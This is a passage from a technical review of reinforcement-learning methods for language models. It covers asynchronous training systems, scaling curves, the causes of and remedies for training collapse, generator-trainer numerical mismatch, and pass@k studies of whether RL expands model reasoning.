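A conventional system can increase its throughput by generating answers for many updates at once, which keeps every GPU's batch large. But as the answers get older, the policy eventually learns less from each one. In the PipelineRL experiments with a seven-billion-parameter model on 128 H100s, conventional training was stable with up to 32 updates per round of generation and diverged with 64. PipelineRL reached the same reward in about half the time of the 32-update run, mostly because it processed answers twice as fast. The researchers simulated the conventional system within their own software and partly estimated its speed, so the factor of two is approximate.

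*DORA* runs several versions of the policy at once. New answers start with the latest weights, while unfinished ones continue with the weights they started with. As an old version's answers finish, the system moves the remaining ones onto fewer GPUs and gives the freed GPUs to newer versions. It can move the attention caches with the answers because each answer keeps the same weights.

On 128 GPUs, DORA processed answers 2.12 times as fast as synchronous training, but only 1.11 times as fast as a system that finishes old answers with new weights. Both systems avoid waiting for long answers to finish, which accounts for most of the improvement. *DORA* also reports an 8.2-fold speed-up, but this applies only to the part of generation that can't overlap with training. Meituan, the Chinese company that developed DORA, reports overall speed-ups of two to four times in its large training runs.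 Generation itself sped up most on agent tasks, where answer lengths vary most.

### Asynchronous training in 2026

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) describes most large-scale reinforcement learning for language models as still synchronous. By September, DeepSeek had switched to asynchronous generation for nearly all its reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

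*WAR* (2026), a paper on speeding up synchronous generation for agents, points out that synchronous training is more stable than asynchronous training and easier to debug and reproduce. *GAC* (2026) compared the two and found that the lag in asynchronous training makes collapse more likely.

Asynchronous systems differ in whether generation and training share GPUs. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training software whose fully asynchronous mode requires separate GPUs for each. Engineers have to decide how many GPUs to assign to each task, and the best split varies with answer length and model size. DeepSeek instead uses the same GPUs for both. It generates answers until there are enough for an update, interrupts the unfinished ones to train, and resumes them afterwards. This avoids choosing a split, but generation and training do not run at the same time.

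GRPO reintroduces some of the waiting, because one slow answer delays its whole group. The finished answers get older while they wait (*Li²SAO*, 2026). *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization* avoids this by sampling one answer per prompt and using a value model to estimate the expected reward. For an eight-billion-parameter policy, a value model of the same size would add back the 128 GB that GRPO had saved. Other systems still leave some GPUs idle because generation and training depend on each other, according to *ReFlow* (2026).

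### Khatri and colleagues' scaling study

A method that is ahead after a few hundred updates may fall behind in a much longer run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, with experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. The experiments all used online training, so they can help engineers choose between online methods but don't show how much training on a fixed dataset would improve a model.

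Most runs trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a verifier. In the standard setup, 64 GPUs generated answers and 16 trained the policy, and each update used 16 answers to each of 48 problems. Every 100 updates, the researchers measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They then fitted this curve to the results:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

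Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours and $R_0$ is the starting pass rate. $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises. The researchers usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because early results were less regular.

The combined recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 0.610, a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours and a $B$ of 1.92. According to the formula, it reaches 90% of its total gain by 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% by 16,000. Doubling the compute at that stage adds little, so further progress depends on raising the ceiling.

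To test the predictions, Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a larger run and extended it to 100,000. The later results closely followed the curve. This was a fairly easy test, because the fitted values imply that the run had already made 93% of its total gain by the halfway point and would reach 98% by the end. Still, the shape of the curve mattered. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, fitted to the same early results predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

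The run used about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's training, even though it used newer, faster GPUs and trained a model with about 1% as many parameters.

The study also compared two ways of scheduling generation. One, used to train R1-Zero, generates a large set of answers and then makes several updates on it. The other, PipelineRL, sends new weights to the generators after every update. PipelineRL reached its performance ceiling with considerably less compute because the GPUs spent less time idle. Letting the generators' weights lag by at most four or at most eight updates worked equally well, and ScaleRL uses eight.

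Khatri and colleagues are inconsistent about whether PipelineRL also raises the ceiling. The main text describes the two ceilings as similar, while an appendix says the choice of schedule affects the ceiling as well as the speed. Their longer experiments support the main text. When they replaced PipelineRL in the full recipe with the older schedule and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling stayed within 0.02 of the original, the variation they would expect between repeated runs.

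Other choices raised the ceiling more clearly but required more compute or memory. Allowing answers of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 and moved the midpoint from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. Increasing the batch from 768 to 2,048 answers had nearly the same effect on the ceiling and the midpoint. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a ceiling of 0.710 and outperformed the eight-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute.

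## How each approach becomes unstable, and the remedies

With either approach, the policy can collapse partway through training, which wipes out any savings in compute. Offline training keeps penalizing wrong answers that the policy may have stopped giving long ago. An online policy produces its own training data, so a small error in an update or in the software can feed back into later updates.

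### Why a fixed wrong answer is dangerous

Suppose one wrong answer makes up 10% of the stored answers to a prompt, and each copy has a reward of −1. The simplest offline objective multiplies each answer's reward by its log-probability. Cutting the wrong answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 improves this objective as much as cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01. Because a logarithm has no lower limit, the optimizer can keep improving the objective forever by lowering that probability. Correct answers don't cause this problem, because a log-probability can't rise above zero.

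The push doesn't weaken as the answer disappears, either. A model gives each option a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If an answer has probability $\pi$, each copy in the data pushes its logit down with a strength of $1 - \pi$. Multiplying this by how often the answer appears in the data gives the average push:

| Current probability of the wrong answer | Average push, fixed dataset | Average push, fresh samples |
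|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.0010 |

Training on a fixed dataset keeps lowering a bad answer's probability at full strength, even after the answer has become improbable. Because the same weights produce every answer, this eventually damages the good ones too. On-policy training avoids the problem, according to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025), because the policy rarely samples an improbable answer and so soon stops training against it.

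Le Roux and colleagues showed this with Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics. They had the model write 16 solutions to each problem, then trained it on these for one pass with no KL penalty. The simple loss worked well at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's solutions no longer contained the phrase "The answer is", which the grading program needed. PPO avoided the collapse but stopped improving, because most of the data soon fell outside its clipping range. Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but gave much lower accuracy than the method Le Roux and colleagues propose.

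Anand and colleagues trained code models on human submissions using the same kind of loss, with no importance ratio. Most of these models collapsed, but the spread of the advantages stayed constant throughout, so it can't explain why. The variance of the log-probabilities that the models gave to the dataset's tokens did change. It stayed below 0.12 at very low learning rates, but reached 3,224 and 4,095 in two runs that ended at zero. In the 7B Qwen model, tokens from wrong programs fell further and further below the tokens that the model ranked first. Tokens from correct programs fell too, usually more slowly. Anand and colleagues recommend watching the variance and stopping early, but it is hard to know when to stop because the variance also rose in the runs that improved.

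### Tapered weights and lower baselines

The method of Le Roux and colleagues, TOPR, gives wrong answers less weight as they become less probable. Let $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ be the policy that generated the data. The update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{gen}}}\big[w(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad w(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(y) \ge 0 \\ \min\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{gen}}(y \mid x),\, 1\big) & \text{if } r(y) < 0 \end{cases}$$

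When the wrong answer in the table has fallen to a probability of 0.001, its weight is $0.001/0.1 = 0.01$. This cuts the push from 0.100 to 0.0010, the same as with fresh samples. Correct answers keep their full weight, so the policy can still learn from one that it has come to consider unlikely. This makes the gradient somewhat biased, but it keeps the variance low. (The loss behind PCL-Reasoner-V1.5 also has a weight that shrinks as an answer becomes less probable.)

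The cap of 1 guards against the opposite case, a wrong answer that has become much more probable. Uncapped importance ratios did as well as TOPR in the standard setup, but only the training software's limit on gradient size was hiding a problem. The gradients grew as the policy moved away from its data. Le Roux and colleagues then raised that limit and used a dataset in which 60% of the solutions were wrong. Without the cap, the share of the model's solutions with bad reasoning rose from 12% before training to 31% after it, whereas TOPR still improved the model.

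Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, leave the weights alone and lower the baseline, the number subtracted from each reward. On-policy, the baseline affects only the noise. Off-policy, it changes where training ends up. Take a prompt for which the generator gives one correct answer, A, 15% of the time, another correct answer, B, 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 75% of the time. Rewards are +1 and −1, so the mean reward is −0.5. If each answer has its own logit, their theorem gives these final policies:

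| Baseline | Final probability of A | Final probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 60% | 40% |
| −0.8 | 65% | 35% |
| −0.6 | 90% | 10% |
| −0.5 (the mean) | 100% | 0% |

A baseline of −1 gives wrong answers no weight, so training is supervised learning on the correct ones. As the baseline rises, the policy becomes less varied, and when the baseline reaches the mean reward, the policy keeps only answer A. This does no harm here because A is correct. But a language model has to answer thousands of different prompts with the same parameters, and Arnal and colleagues argue that losing so much variety would harm it.

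They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, replacing the model that generated the training responses every 250 updates. All seven runs that used the mean reward as the baseline collapsed. Seven runs with a baseline just 0.1 lower were more stable. Higher baselines made training collapse sooner, while much lower ones slowed learning. GRPO may have the same problem because it also subtracts the mean reward, but the theorem doesn't apply to GRPO directly, since it covers a loss without importance ratios or clipping.

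Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds $\delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to the objective for every answer, right or wrong. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) therefore interprets the method as supervised training on the generator's own output, which keeps the policy close to its data. In an outside test reported in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, the lower baseline averaged 48.4% accuracy across seven benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. Scores rose on four benchmarks, including grade-school mathematics, but fell on the three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems.

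Le Roux and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the baseline. TOPR worked best when correct answers carried only 10% to 20% of the total weight. If half the stored answers are correct, that requires a baseline of 0.6 to 0.8, far above the mean reward of zero. The two results are compatible because TOPR's weights limit the damage from wrong answers, so wrong answers can safely count for more. Without such weights, a lower baseline is safer.

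### How DPO lowers the probability of preferred answers

DPO is partly protected from instability because a pair of answers has less effect on training once the policy separates them clearly. It did much better than the simple loss in the grade-school mathematics test. But DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that driving the rejected answer's probability to zero is enough to minimize the loss. The preferred answer often becomes less probable too, as in Tang and colleagues' runs with a similar loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same drop on test prompts, so it isn't limited to the training data.

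Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and study where the lost probability goes. In their simplest experiment, they trained models on one prompt and one pair of single-token answers. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of the preferred answer | Opposing or unwanted answers that gained |
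|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None (the gains went to other spellings of "yes") |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |

The first case is harmless, but in the others a model trained to prefer one answer moved toward its opposite. The cause is how models represent words. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the model's internal state. Suppose the vectors have two numbers, the first for how negative the word is and the second for everything else: "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.2, −1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). Training on "No" over "Never" moves the internal state in the direction of the difference between their vectors, which is (−0.2, 1). The negativity the two words share mostly cancels in this difference,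 and the small remainder, −0.2, points toward "Yes". Adding the difference to the internal state changes the logits by −0.2 for "No", −1.24 for "Never" and +0.2 for "Yes". This widens the gap between "No" and "Never", as intended, but once "Never" has become rare, each further step moves probability from "No" to "Yes".

Longer answers can have the same problem. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to raise their refusal rates with DPO. Each model generated two answers per prompt, and a judge model preferred refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals and therefore very similar. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the unsafe training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates also fell on test prompts.

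These were the models' own answers, sampled just before training, so starting with on-policy data does not prevent the problem. Sampling during training might have helped, because the judge would then have rejected the new harmful answers.

Razin and colleagues fixed this problem by measuring how similarly the model represented the two answers in each pair and keeping only the 5% of pairs that differed most. This raised the refusal rate more than the usual remedy, which adds a supervised loss term for the preferred answer. However, it discards nearly all the data, and the problem returned when they kept much more than 15% of the pairs.

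According to a summary in *MaPPO* (2025), DPO can also shift probability from almost every answer to the one that was already most likely under the model. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that GRPO, too, often lowers the probability of correct answers or barely raises it.

### Entropy collapse and length collapse

Online training can reduce a policy's variety even when every reward is correct and every answer is sampled from the current policy. Suppose a policy solves a problem one way 30% of the time, a second way 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Both solutions get a reward of 1, and the pass rate is 0.4, so both have an advantage of 0.6. But the first appears three times as often, so its logit rises three times as fast, by 0.18 per unit of learning rate compared with 0.06. Common solutions therefore become more likely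 relative to rare ones that are just as good. Eventually all the answers in a group look alike and get the same reward, so the advantages are zero and the reward does nothing to restore the lost variety.

Clipping can make this worse because it restrains rare tokens more than common ones. With the usual limit of 1.2, a correct token that starts at a probability of 0.01 gets no further push from the current batch once it reaches 0.012. A token that starts at 0.9 never reaches the limit, because that would require a probability of 1.08. *BAPO* (2025) reports that GRPO on older answers clipped more tokens, lost entropy faster and became less stable, which is consistent with this explanation.

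Response length can collapse in a similar way, as it did in Meta's online DPO runs with a fixed reference policy. A policy that has learned to favor short answers rarely generates long ones, so it has little chance to learn that more reasoning would help.

GRPO's formula adds its own bias because it divides each answer's contribution by its length. Each token in a correct 500-token answer is reinforced four times as strongly as each token in a correct 2,000-token answer. When answers are wrong, each token in a long answer is penalized less than each token in a short one. Whether answers grow or shrink therefore depends partly on how often the policy is right.

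### How online training suddenly collapses

Loss of variety is usually gradual, whereas rewards can crash within a few updates. Song and colleagues found that asynchronous GRPO runs on Llama models collapsed when the refresh interval times the learning rate was too high. They suggest that an old batch of answers gives a slightly wrong gradient, and that the error grows with the distance the policy has moved since its last synchronization. Synchronizing resets the error, but if the error points in the direction the policy was already moving, it reinforces that movement, and the drift can continue into the next cycle. Because the Adam optimizer keeps the size of each step roughly constant, a drifting policy moves at a steady speed until it leaves the region where the loss is a reliable guide.

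If this is right, a run should collapse once the learning rates of its updates add up to a fixed total. In both Llama models that total was $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, whatever the refresh interval, and in Qwen3-8B it was twice as high. The agreement is less exact than it looks because Song and colleagues recorded collapses only at synchronizations, so with an interval of 32 they couldn't tell a failure at update 5 from one at update 32. They also assume that the errors reinforce the drift, without proving it for GRPO.

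Song and colleagues' longer runs provide better support. With an interval of 32, a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ led to collapse after 320 updates, but a rate of $8 \times 10^{-8}$ was still stable after about 1,400. The slightly lower rate prevented the drift rather than just slowing it. They also looked for an early warning in the similarity between successive gradients. Close to the threshold, the similarity stayed low until shortly before the reward fell, which left little time to react.

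Wrong answers again seem to cause much of the trouble. In the earlier GRPO group of two correct and six wrong answers, the positive and negative advantages each total 3.46, so they balance. But the loss multiplies these advantages by log-probabilities, and *ASymPO* (2026) shows how that can upset the balance when the log-probabilities of old answers no longer share a common scale. If the average negative log-probability per token is 0.3 for the correct answers and 0.6 for the wrong ones, the two sides contribute 1.04 and 2.08, and the wrong answers dominate the loss.

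*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* reports that when a below-average answer contains a token the current policy would almost never choose, the harmful updates come mainly from the text after that token. This makes sense because, after that token, the policy is training on a situation it would hardly ever reach. Online training on old answers therefore has the same weakness as offline training.

Long agent tasks are especially prone to likelihood displacement because correct and incorrect attempts answer the same question and often share many steps, so lowering the probability of the failures also lowers that of the successes. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes the result in search agents as a "death spiral". As attempts become less probable, the failures among them have a disproportionate effect on the gradient, which further reduces the probability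 of similar correct attempts. This can happen in online training, so sampling new answers doesn't fully prevent likelihood displacement.

### When generation and training software disagree

Generation and training software can compute different probabilities from identical weights, so an answer may be slightly off-policy under the trainer's probabilities even if it was generated with the latest weights.

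The differences come from rounding. BF16, a common number format for training, has gaps of about 0.008 between neighboring values just above 1. Adding 0.003 to 1 therefore gives 1, and adding 0.003 again still gives 1. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives about 1.008. The result depends on the order of addition, and generation software adds numbers in a different order from training software.

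Small errors can compound over a long answer. If the trainer's probability for every token is 1.001 times the generator's, its probability for a 10,000-token answer is about 22,000 times the generator's. If the ratio for every token is 0.999, the ratio for the whole answer is about 0.00005. If each token's ratio were instead off by 0.1% in a random direction, independently of the others, the errors would mostly cancel out and typically change the answer's ratio by about 10%.

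But the errors don't cancel completely, because the generator more often samples tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the trainer does. Over the generator's samples, the average logarithm of the ratio is the negative of the KL divergence between the two programs' distributions. If that divergence is 0.001 per token, the average log ratio for a 10,000-token answer is −10, which corresponds to a ratio of about 0.00005. Yet the ratio must average exactly 1 over all possible answers. A few answers must therefore have enormous ratios, which makes correcting with whole-answer ratios extremely noisy.

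PPO's usual ratio doesn't reveal the mismatch because the trainer computes both of its probabilities. The ratio starts at 1 even if the generator's probability was quite different. Ritter and colleagues cite earlier research that measured the KL divergence between the two programs and found that sudden increases in it contributed to the collapse of GRPO runs.

Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to rounding differences. In these models, a router selects which parts of the network, called experts, process each token. When two experts have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change the selection, so different weights process the token and its probability may jump instead of shifting slightly. This is a likely reason why GRPO often needs extra measures to stay stable on such models, as Databricks noted when it trained KARL.

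### Correcting the mismatch or removing it

One group of remedies changes the loss. The standard correction weights each token by an importance ratio, here the trainer's probability divided by the generator's. Engineers can cap this ratio to reduce variance, as Yao and colleagues proposed for this mismatch in 2025. With a cap of 2, a token with a ratio of 5 gets a weight of 2. The cap also biases the estimate toward the generator's distribution. The same kind of ratio can also correct for lag, and in Pan's runs with very old answers it prevented a severe loss of accuracy.

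GSPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, uses the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios. In the 10,000-token example, this mean is 1.001, while the product is 22,000. Using the mean removes nearly all the noise but also most of the correction, which leaves the method heavily biased when the two policies really differ. Old data can still harm training with GSPO. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for GSPO, GRPO and another variant, DAPO, as the number of updates per batch of answers rose from 4 to 16. The paper's method, SIS, raised accuracy at every setting but didn't stop the decline. SIS accepted 80% to 95% of the tokens as still effectively on-policy, which suggests that a small minority of tokens causes most of the harm.

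Other developers discard the worst data. DeepSeek-V3.2 drops whole answers that are very unlikely under the current policy, and IcePop drops individual tokens whose ratio is too far from 1. This removes the updates most likely to destabilize training and takes almost no extra computation, but it wastes some of the generated text and biases training toward text to which the two programs assign similar probabilities. A rule based on the probability of the whole answer could also drop long answers more often, because the differences add up over more tokens.

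A second group of remedies reduces the mismatch at its source. In 2025 Qi and colleagues proposed using FP16, an older 16-bit format whose gaps between adjacent numbers just above 1 are eight times smaller than those of BF16. But FP16 covers a much narrower range, so very small gradients can round to zero unless the software scales them up first. Engineers can go further and make both programs do their arithmetic in exactly the same order, so that the results agree to the last bit when the weights are the same.

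Ritter and colleagues find neither group of remedies satisfactory. The ratios add variance, and modifying the generation software makes it slower. Even if the generation and training software matched perfectly, an asynchronous system would still have lag. Their method, OAPL, puts the generator's recorded probabilities into its regression loss, so the loss reflects differences from both the software mismatch and the lag.

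### How useful very old answers can be

If most old tokens are harmless, a method that removes only the worst ones should be able to learn from very old data. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) tested this in *Prosperity before Collapse* on six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Every answer used for training came from a policy at least 256 updates old, a delay at which existing methods perform worse or collapse.

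M2PO limits the second moment of the importance ratios, which is the average of their squares. Squaring gives outliers more weight. If 999 tokens have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 20, the average ratio is only 1.02, but the average square is 1.40. M2PO removes extreme tokens until the second moment is low enough and leaves the rest unchanged. Ordinary clipping applies the same fixed range to every token, regardless of how extreme the ratios are across the batch. At high lag, M2PO reduced the share of clipped tokens from 1.22% to 0.06%.

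On eight benchmarks, M2PO matched the accuracy of on-policy training. Zheng and colleagues conclude that old data can be as informative as fresh data if the loss handles it properly. This is good evidence that clipping, and not just the age of the data, limits GRPO's performance. It doesn't show that a fixed dataset would work equally well, because later versions of the policy kept supplying new answers, so the data still improved during training, though with a long delay.

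### Is offline training more stable?

Lu and colleagues claim that offline training is more stable than GRPO, and they are partly right. With a fixed dataset, a policy that gets worse during training can't make its own training data worse. If the loss has no importance ratio, training doesn't use the generator's probabilities, so rounding differences between the generation and training programs can't destabilize it.

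But a fixed dataset has the longest possible lag, because its answers are never updated to match the policy, and wrong answers that have become improbable stay in the data permanently. The code models collapsed without any online loop, as did training with the simple loss in the grade-school mathematics test. Exact on-policy sampling is safer in this respect, although it doesn't prevent length collapse.

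The choice of loss seems to matter more than whether the data are fixed. Lu and colleagues trained PCL-Reasoner-V1.5 on the same answers for 800 updates at a learning rate of up to $10^{-6}$ and report no collapse. Summed over all updates, the learning rate may have been as much as 25 times the total at which the Llama GRPO runs collapsed. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and training, but it fits the other evidence that offline training is easy to keep stable when the loss limits the effect of improbable wrong answers, the learning rate is low and there are few passes through the data. Saying the same of all offline training would be an overstatement.

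Offline failures are also harder to notice. An online run continually scores new answers, so a collapse shows up in the reward almost at once. An offline run produces no new answers, and its loss can keep improving while the policy gets worse, as happened with the models that stopped refusing unsafe requests. To catch this, engineers have to generate and score test answers at regular intervals, which uses some of the compute that offline training saves.

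## What the model learns and what it forgets

A stable training run can still change a model in ways that its average score doesn't show. Higher accuracy may mean that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only that it succeeds more often on problems it already solved sometimes. The model may also have lost skills that nobody was testing.

### Many attempts at the same problem

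To tell new ability from better reliability, researchers let a model try each problem many times and count the problems it solves at least once. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second never. Its average accuracy has risen from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one. With seven or more attempts per problem, the base model solves more problems on average than the trained model.

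Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in nearly everything they tested. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other developers had trained online using GRPO or a close variant. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Coding models, including DeepCoder, and a model for mathematics problems that include pictures showed the same trend.

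The researchers also ran online training themselves with six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and the choice made little difference. During training, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Sampling 32 answers per prompt instead of 8 helped only slightly. The loss of variety in outputs explains part of the fall, but when the researchers raised the sampling temperature until the trained model's outputs were as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts.

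Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training draws on reasoning the base model already has. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems. By contrast, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model no matter how many attempts each was allowed.

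### What pass@k can and cannot show

With enough attempts, a model may reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On grade-school mathematics, the base model produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it did so for five of the six clear cases.

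*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the result are correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model that Yue and colleagues also tested outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Guessing probably explains some of the crossover in mathematics, but it can't explain all of it, because the coding models showed the same trend and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

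Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts on average, its pass@256 on that problem is already 1 to 14 decimal places, so training it to solve the problem every time can't raise the score. Losing a rare solution to another problem does lower the overall score, so pass@256 can fall even while the model learns a good deal.

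Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems and tracked which ones it could solve at least once in 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some problems that it had failed before training, mostly early on, but it could no longer solve a larger number of others, so the falling total hid the gains. No finite number of failed attempts can prove that the untrained model was unable to solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so training may only have made rare solutions more common.

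The crossover isn't universal, since OAPL and GRPO both stayed ahead of the untrained model in Ritter and colleagues' mathematics experiments. For many uses, reliability matters most. One correct answer among 256 is very useful if a test suite can identify it, but of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is.

### Longer training

The runs that Yue and colleagues studied may have been too short. *BroRL* (2025) cites an earlier project, ProRL, as evidence that prolonged training can expand the range of problems a model solves. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers a theory that would reconcile the two results. In this theory, training first reinforces answers that are already likely, so the range shrinks, but rarer correct answers may gain probability if training continues.

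Extra updates alone don't seem to be enough. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, Chen, Zheng and colleagues saw average accuracy on two hard benchmarks rise only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, 64% of the training weight was on problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight. ProRL trained for longer but also periodically reset the reference policy and the optimizer. BroRL instead samples many more answers per prompt, on the theory that larger groups weaken a harmful part of the update that comes from unsampled answers.

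### When every answer in a group is wrong

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, works out how often this happens with groups of eight:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that all eight answers are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 92.3% |
| 5% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 43.0% |

The closed-form optimum raises the total probability of correct answers on any problem that the reference policy sometimes solves, so in theory no correct answer should be lost. But training uses only small samples, and the policy uses the same weights for every problem. While group after group for a hard problem contains only wrong answers, updates from easier problems keep changing the policy and may make the rare correct solution even less likely before it appears in a group.

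Zhou therefore predicts that the losses fall mainly on problems that the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. To test this, he trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO but treated problems at risk of being lost differently. When the base model got a problem wrong in all eight sampled answers, training on that problem only kept the policy close to the base model. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this improved both single-attempt accuracy and the number of problems solved when the model was given many attempts. The method helps preserve the base model's rare solutions, but it can't supply solutions the base model lacks.

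All-wrong groups can still teach something if the loss doesn't subtract the group's mean. With a reward of −1 for each wrong answer, the update makes those answers less probable and leaves more probability for others, some of which may be correct. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems with no correct answer among eight, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's level on difficult benchmarks. Their full method, BBG, concentrates on such problems, skips those the model already solves often, and gives correct answers less weight. The table shows pass@256 in percent:

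| Benchmark | Untrained model | Ordinary policy gradient | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

BBG clearly prevents most of the loss. The evidence that it adds anything is weaker, because the only large gain is on AIME 2025, where ten points correspond to three problems.

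A stronger model can supply solutions that the student never samples, and supervised training raises their probability however unlikely the student was to write them. This is the simplest explanation for the distilled model's lead at every number of attempts. Supervised examples can also help when they solve only part of the task. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trained models to apply four text transformations in a row. Direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy because correct rollouts were rare. A supervised warm-up on combined transformations reached about 40% in one version of the task and 48% in the other. Reinforcement learning then raised these to about 50% and 61%, with half as many training tokens as the direct runs.

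### Combining existing skills

Benchmarks like AIME can't show whether reinforcement learning taught a model a new skill, because nobody knows exactly what the model learned in pretraining. Some researchers therefore use artificial tasks made of known parts. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned through reinforcement learning to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. It then wrote fully correct programs for 60% to 70% of the problems that combined features in ways it had not trained on, such as a moving box with gravity, up from almost none before training. It still failed on new kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths.

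In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They recorded the structure of each solution as well as whether it was correct. The trained models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training and used solution structures that were new to them, which pass@k alone would not have revealed.

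Researchers disagree about how much the model must know before reinforcement learning. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that the component skills are enough. A one-billion-parameter Llama model first learned these skills by supervised training, then practiced combining them by reinforcement learning. It scored 36.9% on the hardest test of generalization, compared with 10.5% after supervised training on the combinations. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that the model also needed to have seen some combinations. Reinforcement learning extended its ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts only if the supervised data had included some two-part examples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable order of problems can change how much the model must already know.

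Two studies of the models' internals favor the view that training mostly strengthens what is already in the model. According to *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026), the weights move along a nearly straight line, and later training mainly amplifies the reasoning paths set in the earliest stages. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the output distribution but not the model's internal representation of arithmetic errors.

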